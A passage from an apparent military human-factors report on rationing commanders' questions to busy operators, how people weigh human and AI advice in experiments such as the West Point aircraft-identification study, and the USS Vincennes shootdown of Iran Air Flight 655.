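In McFarlane's example, one player saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate or mediated ones and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, unless small differences in how promptly an answer comes are critical.

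An immediate answer was also more likely to be wrong, so a captain who insists on one may get a worse reply as well as disturbing the radar picture. With negotiation, however, some requests wait a long time or never get done. A captain who uses it should say how long the question can wait.

Players differed greatly in how they coped with interruptions. McFarlane noticed that some seemed to keep the game running in their heads while they matched shapes, and went straight back to the right place. Others seemed to forget the diplomats they couldn't see. How well people said beforehand that they handled interruptions didn't predict how well they did, so a commander would learn more by watching operators answer questions during a drill than by asking them how they cope. But the method people said they preferred after playing tended to be the one they had done best with. About half preferred negotiation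 and the rest were split among the other three methods, so a single rule won't suit everyone on a watch team.

Working with a partner can reduce the harm from an interruption. *Does teaming up make you less vulnerable to task interruption?* (Tremblay, Vachon and colleagues, 2010) compared people working alone and in pairs in a simulated crisis. Interruptions harmed both, but harmed the pairs less. The pairs were no quicker to resume, because they had to spend time coordinating. Tremblay and colleagues conclude that a fast recovery isn't necessarily a good one, so resumption lag, the time taken to return to the task, doesn't fully measure the damage.

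### Help with catching up

When a commander has to ask a question, software might help the person who answered it catch up afterwards. Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* with 12 people who each played the commander of a drone team protecting a convoy. At intervals, the experimenters sent them to another room to do puzzles for a minute. Half had a timeline of important events, such as an attack on the convoy or the loss of a drone, and could select an event to see it on the map.

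The timeline made no significant difference to recovery time, the quality of decisions or the safety of the convoy. The six military participants, all officer cadets, took an average of 25 seconds longer to recover with the timeline than without it, but with so few people the difference may be mostly chance. Computer logs showed that only two participants ever touched the timeline. It was on a tablet, away from the large wall displays, and people found it distracting to look between them. Most compared the map with their memory of how it had looked before they left.

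St. John and colleagues compared several aids in their air-picture experiment. One replayed the missed period at 20 times normal speed. People who had it reported changes more slowly than people with no aid, yet they used it more than 30 times in every scenario. Another aid automatically listed each change with its time and the aircraft concerned. People with the list reported changes 57 percent faster than those with the plain display and missed none.

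The list in this experiment was always right, whereas software on a ship would sometimes miss changes or raise false alarms. A colleague who watches the screen and says "two new contacts, and track 12 has started to descend" provides the same kind of list without software.

More recent work has tried to direct people's attention. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used a similar convoy task with 25 military students, whom they called away twice in each run. When an eye tracker showed that a student had missed an important change for three seconds, the display highlighted it. Scores rose significantly, although 88 percent of the students said they hadn't noticed the highlights. The time to a first decision after an interruption didn't change significantly, so the benefit probably came from noticing more throughout the mission. In a follow-up with 35 participants, *Attention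 Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026) found that visual cues combined with sounds, which can reach someone looking at another screen, led to higher scores than visual cues alone.

### When a question is worth asking

A commander should stop and ask only if doing so is expected to prevent more harm from error than the delay and disruption together would cause.

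Suppose a captain is about to treat an approaching aircraft as harmless but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is hostile. A mistake in either direction would mean a loss of 100, so deciding now has an expected loss of 20. The radar operator could examine the track more closely, and she is wrong on such questions one time in ten. If the captain follows her answer, the chance of a mistake falls to 10 percent. This reduces the expected loss by 10, to 10, but the delay adds a loss of 4.

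Now suppose answering makes the operator 3 percentage points more likely to miss another threat, which would also be a loss of 100. The disruption adds 3 to the expected loss from asking, bringing it to 7, so the captain should ask. If answering makes her 8 points more likely to miss the other threat, the expected loss is 12 and the captain shouldn't ask. At 6 points, asking and not asking are equally good.

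Those percentages depend on how busy the watch is. Suppose the operator takes a minute to answer and another 15 seconds to catch up, roughly the recovery time in the drone experiment. If a threat that only she would catch appears every 40 minutes on average, the chance that one appears in those 75 seconds is about 3 percent. If one appears every 15 minutes, the chance is about 8 percent. The chance that she misses a threat is at most this high, since she might still notice it in time when she looks back. A question worth asking on a quiet watch can be too risky on a busy one, when a captain is likely to have the most questions.

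The quality of the answer matters as much as the time it takes. If the operator were wrong one time in five, following her answer would lead to a mistake 20 percent of the time, the same as not asking. The question would be worthless even if she replied instantly. A question is also worthless if every possible answer leads to the same action. In the example, a reply of "harmless" from the more accurate operator would lower the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 20 percent to about 3 percent. A captain who would fire at anything above a 0.1 percent chance would still fire, and so has no reason to ask.

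Decision theorists call the expected gain the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) turns it into a procedure for AI programs deciding whether to question their users. The program estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the program acts. The penalty is the same for every question, which would be a poor assumption on a warship, where the burden of a question increases with the operator's workload.

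A captain won't do these calculations while an aircraft is approaching. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which people who had been given the best rule for ordering their tasks couldn't apply it once the time pressure was high enough. But a crew can work out beforehand which questions are usually worth asking each station, and which ones to stop asking when the watch gets busy.

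### How forces ration questions

The most thorough way armed forces limit questions is to decide before an operation what the commander will need to know. American and NATO staffs draw up a short list of the commander's critical information requirements, which cover both the enemy and the commander's own forces. One might be whether the enemy's reserve has started to move. Anyone who learns the answer reports it at once, without waiting to be asked. Staffs choose the items by identifying the facts that would change the decisions they expect the commander to face, which is the value-of-information rule in practice.

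The list saves the commander from interrupting people one after another to find out whether anything has changed. But it works only for decisions that somebody foresaw, and only while it stays short. If a staff marks forty things as critical, the commander could be interrupted for any of them.

Questions that aren't on the list can go through a formal request for information. A staff section checks whether anyone already has the answer and, if not, sends the request to whoever is best placed to find it. Requests to intelligence staffs commonly give the latest time at which the answer will still be of value, so analysts can tell which requests can wait and which are no longer worth answering. The process protects analysts much as McFarlane's mediated interruptions protected his players. It is useful for planning the next day's operations but too slow for responding to an approaching missile.

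Headquarters also collect questions into briefings at fixed times, part of a daily timetable that American staffs call the battle rhythm. McFarlane found that scheduled interruptions were worst for the main task, but his players had nobody to take over the game while they were away. A staff officer who leaves a deputy at the desk avoids most of that loss, unlike one who briefs the commander while still responsible for a live screen. A fact from the morning briefing may also be wrong by noon, and the commander may be reluctant to ask again before the next one.

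Some commanders bypass their staff and send a trusted officer to look. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War*, calls this a "directed telescope" and describes how Napoleon used his aides for it. Gary Griffin's U.S. Army study traces the practice into the twentieth century. In the Second World War, Field Marshal Montgomery's team of young liaison officers visited forward headquarters during the day and told him in the evening what they had seen.

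The commander can send an officer whose judgement he knows to visit the unit, and compare that officer's answer with the official reports. The unit doesn't have to write anything while it is fighting. But the visitor still interrupts it by asking questions, which its commander may feel obliged to stop and answer. Subordinate commanders often resent the visitor as a spy, particularly when a junior officer's impressions reach the top before their own report does. The staff may feel that the commander has stopped trusting them. If units respond by showing visitors only what looks good, the observations become less reliable. The visitor also sees one place on one day, and may assume from one tired battalion that the whole corps is tired.

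The evidence for all these arrangements comes from experience and history. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors a directed telescope catches, or how many errors result from formal requests that arrive too late. The experiments support moving questions away from busy moments, but they don't show which arrangement does this best.

### Whether it is cheaper to ask a machine

Asking a machine seems to avoid the largest hidden harm, since the radar operator stays at her screen. In the captain's case, suppose a program can examine the track in a few seconds, so the delay does a harm of only 1, but the program is wrong 15 percent of the time. Following it lowers the average harm from a mistake from 20 to 15, a net gain of 4. Asking the operator gives a net gain of 3 on the quiet watch and a net loss of 2 on the busy watch. The program is less accurate than the operator, but it is the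 better one to ask on both watches, purely because asking it does less harm.

That advantage depends on knowing the program's error rate. If the program is wrong 20 percent of the time, the captain loses 1 by asking. If nobody knows how often it is wrong, the captain may want the operator to check the answer, which brings back the delay and the interruption. The check is quick only if the program also shows evidence the captain can verify alone, such as the aircraft's recent altitudes. Producing that evidence can take time: in the Brazilian test described earlier, the main language model took nearly three times as long when it also had to justify its answers. Newer models on better computers are far faster, but someone still has to read the justification.

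Asking a machine also interrupts the person who asks. *Counting the Wait* (2026) treats the time someone spends waiting for a computer as a short interruption, with the same kinds of effects afterward, including slower work and more errors. It cites evidence that even brief delays can push people from fluent, largely automatic work into checking each step. A captain who looks away from the air picture to read a screen also has a resumption lag. Returning to the machine is much easier. In *Souffleur* (2026), civilians who broke off a spoken conversation with an AI for at least a minute resumed it in about three seconds, nearly always on the same subject. The conversation had paused while they were away, but a battle would have continued.

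Because each question carries only a small loss, people may also ask many more of them. Ten queries with a loss of 1 each cancel the entire gain from the operator's answer. The rule applies to each question separately, and later questions are usually worth less because less doubt remains.

AI agents also ask people questions. An agent in the Pentagon's Agent Network, for instance, might need to ask a commander to clarify an order. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant that weighs the value of each question against the burden of asking it. The assistant satisfied people's preferences in 56 to 59 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for a program trained to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percent better than a program that always asked. These tests were not military,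 but they suggest that a program can ask fewer questions and still understand its user just as well.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on the same person for help. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks. But the search uses up the agent's time, and each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, so at some point it should ask, then do other work while it waits for the reply. A commander's attention is much scarcer than an agent's time. Twelve agents each asking one question that took 15 seconds to answer would use up three minutes of the commander's time, as long as the Colorado team has to judge a missile warning.

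## How people weigh advice in the moment: the experiments

A commander usually has an opinion before advice arrives and must decide how far to change it. Psychologists have measured how far people change their minds after hearing advice from other people and from machines. Most of their subjects were students or members of the public, but a few experiments used military tasks and one tested future Army officers.

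### How far people move toward someone else's estimate

In the standard experiment, a person estimates something, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers call the share of the gap that the person closes the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose an officer thinks an enemy column has 40 vehicles, a scout says 60, and the officer settles on 46. The officer raised the estimate by 6 when the scout's figure was 20 higher, giving the scout's advice a weight of 30 percent.

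*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way from their first view to the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good advice. The average person therefore favoured their own first view even when they had reason to think the adviser was an expert.

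If the officer and the scout count equally well and make independent errors, the best final answer is halfway between their figures, because some of the errors cancel out. If the officer moves only 37 percent of the way towards the scout's figure, the typical error is only about 3 percent larger than at the midpoint. Moving too little matters more when the adviser is much better. If the scout's typical error is half the officer's, the best weight for the scout's figure is 80 percent, and an officer who gives it 48 percent has a typical error about 28 percent larger than necessary. Favouring one's own view therefore does the most harm when people treat a real expert as only a slightly better colleague.

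One common explanation for why people give advice too little weight is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that the habit may also be sensible outside the laboratory, where too much trust can have very bad consequences. That argument applies well to an informant who may be working for the enemy, but much less to a radar operator on the commander's own ship.

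An average weight can hide different habits, since some people average their own figure with the adviser's, while others keep their own or adopt the adviser's outright. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, gave German and Chinese participants several imperfect measurements of a quantity, so that nobody needed local knowledge. Both groups gave advice too little weight, but the Chinese participants gave it more weight than the Germans did, mainly because they averaged the two figures more often. An earlier comparison had found Japanese students readier than French ones to take advice. But its questions covered such things as when the Empire State Building was completed, so the Japanese students may have known less and had better reason to defer. In a coalition headquarters, officers from different countries may likewise give the same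 report different weight.

### Rank, experience and stress

There is much less evidence about rank. Schultze and Chen expect differences in status to affect how far people follow advice, especially in societies that accept large inequalities of power, but their experiment didn't test this. In a laboratory experiment for the U.S. Navy, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that under stress, people of both high and low status became more receptive to information from others. This is evidence against the familiar idea that leaders stop listening under pressure, although laboratory stress is mild compared with combat.

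Stress can also make the advice itself worse. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites research in which people under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklists but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. If an operator under stress leaves out an important fact, the captain's willingness to listen helps little.

*Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38, with 126 students, whose average age was 19. Each participant chose a route for a convoy after a person recommended one route and a program recommended another. A significantly larger share of the military group rejected both recommendations and chose their own route. They also thought the situation was less risky and found the task less demanding. Their experience may have justified this independence, or it may have made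 them overconfident. The groups differed so much in age that the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from military training.

### Wrong facts and wrong recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, used an aircraft identification task to test two kinds of advice a machine can give an air-defence operator. Some people saw the machine's identification of the aircraft, some saw its recommendation on whether to engage, and some saw both. Advice helped in all three conditions when the machine was right. When it was wrong, the recommendation did more harm than the identification.

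Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, found a limit to this rule. Their 18 participants paired friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task. One kind of software only organised the information they needed, while three others also recommended pairings in different ways. Correct advice made people faster. When the software was right 80 percent of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a pairing than if it only organised information. When it was right 60 percent of the time, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy equally.

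A likely reason is that someone who receives a wrong fact still has to work out what to do, and may notice that something doesn't fit. People can accept a recommendation without doing that work, and are more tempted to if the software is usually right. Eighteen people are too few to settle the matter, but the result agrees with the earlier experiment. It suggests that for decisions that can't be undone, a commander may be safer with software that presents the facts without recommending an action.

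### Players who ignored a flawless adviser

People can also give a machine's advice too little weight. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an online game that the Army Research Laboratory ran with the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with the other players or act against them, and earned points for good decisions. A program suggested a move. In some versions it always suggested the best one, and in others it was designed to make mistakes.

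Players disagreed with the program in two-thirds of their decisions, regardless of how many mistakes it made. Those who said they knew the game well used the program less and scored significantly worse than players who claimed to know less. The least competent players were the most likely to say afterwards that they trusted the program. A commander would therefore learn little about whether a staff officer will use a tool properly by asking the officer.

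The headline slightly oversimplifies the result. Players had to call up the advice themselves, so some of the disagreement may come from people who never looked at it. Those who did look probably had their own strategy, because someone choosing between two moves at random would have disagreed with the program only about half the time. The players also weren't soldiers, and a bad choice lost them only points. The result is still a useful warning that people may not accept a tool just because it is more accurate.

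### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is prone to automation bias and who to algorithm aversion. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify aircraft with the help of a program or a human analyst.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the program's advice. People with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. But "background" combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and use, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the knowledge questions correctly, so a high score reflects exposure to AI more than understanding of it. The difficulty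 of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

All participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and the picture hid some of the features. The first five test rounds were easier, and a careful viewer could always work out the right answer. In the last five, a whole feature might be missing.

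After giving a first answer, the person usually saw a recommendation and could keep or change the answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the advice was correct. They also chose whether to say that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. In one of the nine conditions, the person received no advice.

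Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians did. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. They switched almost as often for a human adviser as for a machine (6.1 against 6.5 percent). The young civilians switched between 11 and 12 percent of the time however the adviser was described. The study's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, but cadets still switched less often.

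Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the testing label as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Commanders should want this response, because an adviser with a good test record deserves more weight, whether it is a program or a person. However, the experimenters assigned the labels at random, so an adviser labeled "well-tested" was no more likely to be right than one labeled untested. The cadets couldn't have known that, and in the field they would depend just as heavily on whoever wrote the label.

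### Counting wrong switches and refusals

The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could have checked the answer themselves. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds in which the AI was wrong.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
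| Failed to switch to correct AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, predicted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 percent figure understates the danger because it includes the rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The predicted 8.3 percent, about one time in twelve, is closer to what a commander needs to know. With so few cadets, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. The range for civilians, 15.0 to 21.3 percent, doesn't overlap with the cadets' range, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

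Even 8.3 percent probably understates how often wrong advice changes a correct answer, because some people had no correct answer to change when the advice arrived. If first answers in these rounds were as good as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three.

The civilians' practice score of 52 percent is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who seems to know, so the cadets' advantage may come partly from being better at recognising aircraft. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

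The figures for rejecting correct advice are much weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would have about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI contradicted them. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include many rounds in which the cadet had already chosen the correct answer and kept it after the AI agreed.

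A rough correction assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. Judging by the practice scores, about 199 of the 258 first answers were already correct. In the other 59 rounds, cadets switched to the correct answer 29 times and kept a wrong answer 30 times. So cadets may have rejected correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them, and the same calculation gives about four times in five for civilians. A slight imbalance between right and wrong advice would change these estimates considerably. Still, the nearly equal figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent don't show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

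Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer isn't always a sign of distrust. A cadet who clearly saw the tail may be right to ignore any adviser. The experiment also couldn't test how people respond when a machine gives no alert, because people without advice had no second chance to answer.

The cadets were taking a survey that lasted a median of 12 minutes, for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course marks. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. They were not commanding anyone, and no lives depended on their answers. The civilians had answered three years earlier, in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots. The result is good evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead than young civilians on this task, but weaker evidence about experienced officers in combat.

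### Whether haste increases reliance

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people rely more on machines when they are short of time, though many researchers treat it as settled that they do. *Offloading Score* (2026), an experiment on people writing software with AI tools, calls the evidence "robust" and cites seven studies, but the military evidence is thinner than that suggests.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, one of the seven studies, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 specialists in pathology (the study of diseased tissue), not soldiers. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate beside each image. For half of the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds. The team has since extended its analysis.

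On a measure similar to the weight of advice, the specialists moved 54 percent of the way toward the program's estimate with the countdown and 48 percent without it. They dropped a correct answer for a wrong one equally often, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, or about 7 percent. But these mistakes were larger with the countdown, with an average error of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could partly be chance.

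On balance, the program also helped the specialists, cutting their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they didn't. Because their unaided estimates were worse in a hurry, the program's advice deserved more weight then, just as the scout's did from an officer who counted badly. Relying more on a machine under pressure is therefore not always a bias. It becomes dangerous when the same conditions make the machine worse too, for example when fog hides a target from both the operator and the camera.

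*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reports the experiment closest to a military task. The 17 participants had an average age of 24, and Baker and colleagues do not describe them as soldiers. They wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light. A marker over each object turned red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if not, and participants had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves whether it was one.

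In some rounds the colour appeared at once and was right 78 percent of the time, and in others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds late and was right 90 percent of the time. When the colour was wrong, people answered correctly 50.2 percent of the time with the instant AI and 61.1 percent with the delayed one. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces blind compliance, while a delay gives people time to form their own view. That is plausible, but the two AIs also differed in accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the delay.

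When the colour was right, people were correct 87.1 percent of the time with the instant AI and 90.3 percent with the delayed one. Overall, people with the instant AI were correct about 79 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent if they had always followed it. People with the delayed AI were correct about 87 percent of the time, three points lower than if they had always followed it. A human check can still be worth having for responsibility, or to catch a particular kind of error, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that a person with 2.5 seconds will improve on the machine's average.

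Older findings are mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. *From 911 to Hospital* cites research in which people relied more on advice when they had little time to look at the problem before it arrived, and were less likely to follow it blindly when they had enough time afterwards. That would explain why operators find it so hard to resist a warning that arrives before they have looked at the screen.

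### Confidence scores, explanations and training

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured how well people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Attempts to improve this helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they are weak evidence of how the same methods would work on trained staff.

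Stating an adviser's confidence as a percentage lets a commander compare it directly with the threshold for acting, but this helps only if the number is a calibrated estimate of the chance that the advice is right. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) tested 26 video-game players, who commanded five aircraft in a naval battle with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. They had 30 seconds for each decision. Half of them saw confidence scores, but these measured how strongly a program favoured its own choice, and a badly trained program can strongly favour a bad choice. The main analysis combined the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the scores helped.

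Their main finding concerns how people learn which adviser to trust. Results depended mostly on when players sent aircraft to defend their carrier, and the defensive adviser tended to recommend sending them too early. But after a bad game, players often delayed their attacks and changed their defence little. They saw the score only after a series of linked decisions and tended to correct the wrong one. A commander who learns only that an operation went badly could make the same mistake and lose trust in the wrong adviser.

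Explanations have a poor record in these experiments, though they are popular with designers. In the Army's game, players who said they knew the game well became less aware of what was happening in it when the program justified its suggestions, and they didn't follow its advice any more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which was not a military study, tested explanations written by a language model. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI's predictions, but not how accurate their decisions were. People relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The most persuasive explanations also made them much slower to answer.

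An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the person can check. A viewer told that "the wing tips are square" can look at the picture again, but an operator given a fluent paragraph about the enemy's probable intentions has nothing to check it against. The experiments above don't compare these two kinds of explanation directly, but the difference could be why explanations so often change people's trust without improving their judgement.

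Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions may explain why its cadets were harder to mislead, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people, which is a healthy combination in someone who must check it. However, in the statistical model, a person's background in AI made no significant difference to whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Military habits, the selection of cadets and skill at the task could also have contributed. A proper test would be to train a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

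Practice with a tool that sometimes fails might work better than lessons. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed more wrong advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Drills could therefore include wrong recommendations, so that crews get used to catching them. But too many would teach crews to expect errors too often, just as drills full of attacks teach them to expect attacks too often.

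### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This keeps their judgement independent, so agreement between the two is evidence that the answer is right. The cadets and civilians in the aircraft experiments all had to do this, so those experiments can't show how much it helped.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied 393 people, who were not military. Each read conflicting documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, then wrote an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, some could use a language model throughout, while others could use it only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

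With 30 minutes, people who started on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the model from the beginning. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the beginning wrote better essays. Extra time greatly helped those who began alone but hardly helped those who began with the model. People rated their own critical thinking much the same in every condition, so they probably couldn't have told which method suited them.

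The essays were scored mainly on the arguments they contained, whereas a commander cares more about whether the decision was right. The reversal still makes sense, because forming an independent view takes time, and someone who runs out of time before finishing has no good view of their own and hasn't made good use of the machine either. A planning staff with an afternoon could reasonably draft its own course of action before opening the software's, but a captain with nine seconds wouldn't have time to.

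Unlike a single person, a watch team can have one officer judge the raw picture while another reads the machine's recommendation, and then compare their answers. Baker and colleagues' results suggest why it matters that the first officer doesn't see the recommendation. They combined their participants' answers into simulated teams of eight, all of whom had seen the same colours. When the instant AI was wrong, these teams were right only 74 percent of the time, because the same wrong colour had misled many of their members.

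## Two kinds of wrong weighing: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

In laboratory experiments, people sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice and sometimes ignore its correct advice. Military crews have made similar mistakes with live missiles. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for a diving fighter, although the ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily. In 2003 US Army crews shot down a British and an American jet that their Patriot air-defence systems had classified as missiles.

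### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The fullest account of the 1988 shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from Aegis, the cruiser's radar and weapons system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then added comments.

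On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military aircraft and airliners. At 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from there for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Its route led almost straight towards the Vincennes.

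Aircraft transponders send codes in several modes. Any aircraft can send Mode III, but Mode II is military, and the crew knew that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100. The airliner sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. The table gives distances in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Detected the aircraft |
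| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Reported Mode II and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon began reporting a descent |
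| 06:54:05 | 10 to 12 miles, still climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Missiles hit the airliner |

Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was directing the gun battle, and his display showed the boats. At 06:50 one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim another that books and equipment fell off the consoles. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

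Rogers depended on the officer he considered his best in air defence to describe the air picture. He heard that an F-14 was approaching, ignoring warnings and not behaving like an airliner. In the last half-minute he heard that it was losing height and gaining speed. One officer, who had watched its altitude rise, told him it might be an airliner. Rogers acknowledged this, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

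Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, apparently because the crew had detected no military radar signals from it. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away and wrong afterwards, so he got worse information by waiting the extra minute.

### What Aegis displayed

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The inquiry contradicts them. Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could.

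An operator who selected the aircraft saw a text readout of its identity label, position, course, speed, altitude, range and transponder codes. For Flight 655, the readout showed Mode III code 6760 and a rising altitude. The four large screens used by the captain and his senior officers showed the aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but couldn't show its altitude in real time.

People assigned the label. Under the task force's rules, every track from Iran began as "unknown assumed enemy", and at 06:50 an operator tagged this one as an F-14. The crew disregarded accurate measurements, but there was no machine classification for them to reject.

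These measurements fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter, but they weren't proof, because Iranian military aircraft had also sent Mode III codes and followed airline routes. Fogarty was more cautious than Kahn and colleagues, writing that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

A second crew read similar data correctly. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and one of her sailors saw a Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet and decided the aircraft was a Haj flight, as crews called the regular service to the Gulf. Another crew member judged that it was no threat to the Sides. The crew had an easier task because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for her.

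### How a climb became a descent

The Mode II code probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor read it on a separate indicator that picked up replies only from a chosen distance. He had to adjust that distance by hand as an aircraft approached, but he left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and that day's atmospheric conditions could have carried it unusually far. Aegis matched transponder replies to tracks automatically and never recorded Mode II for the airliner. When the tactical information coordinator, who managed the shared picture of tracks, had the airliner challenged again, the only reply was Mode III.

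That result should have raised doubts, but the crew had an explanation for it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the officer coordinating air defence accepted the Mode II reading because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both modes. At his request, a sailor checked the published flight schedule and found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. The check was sensible, but its wrong answer probably made the crew more confident in their mistake.

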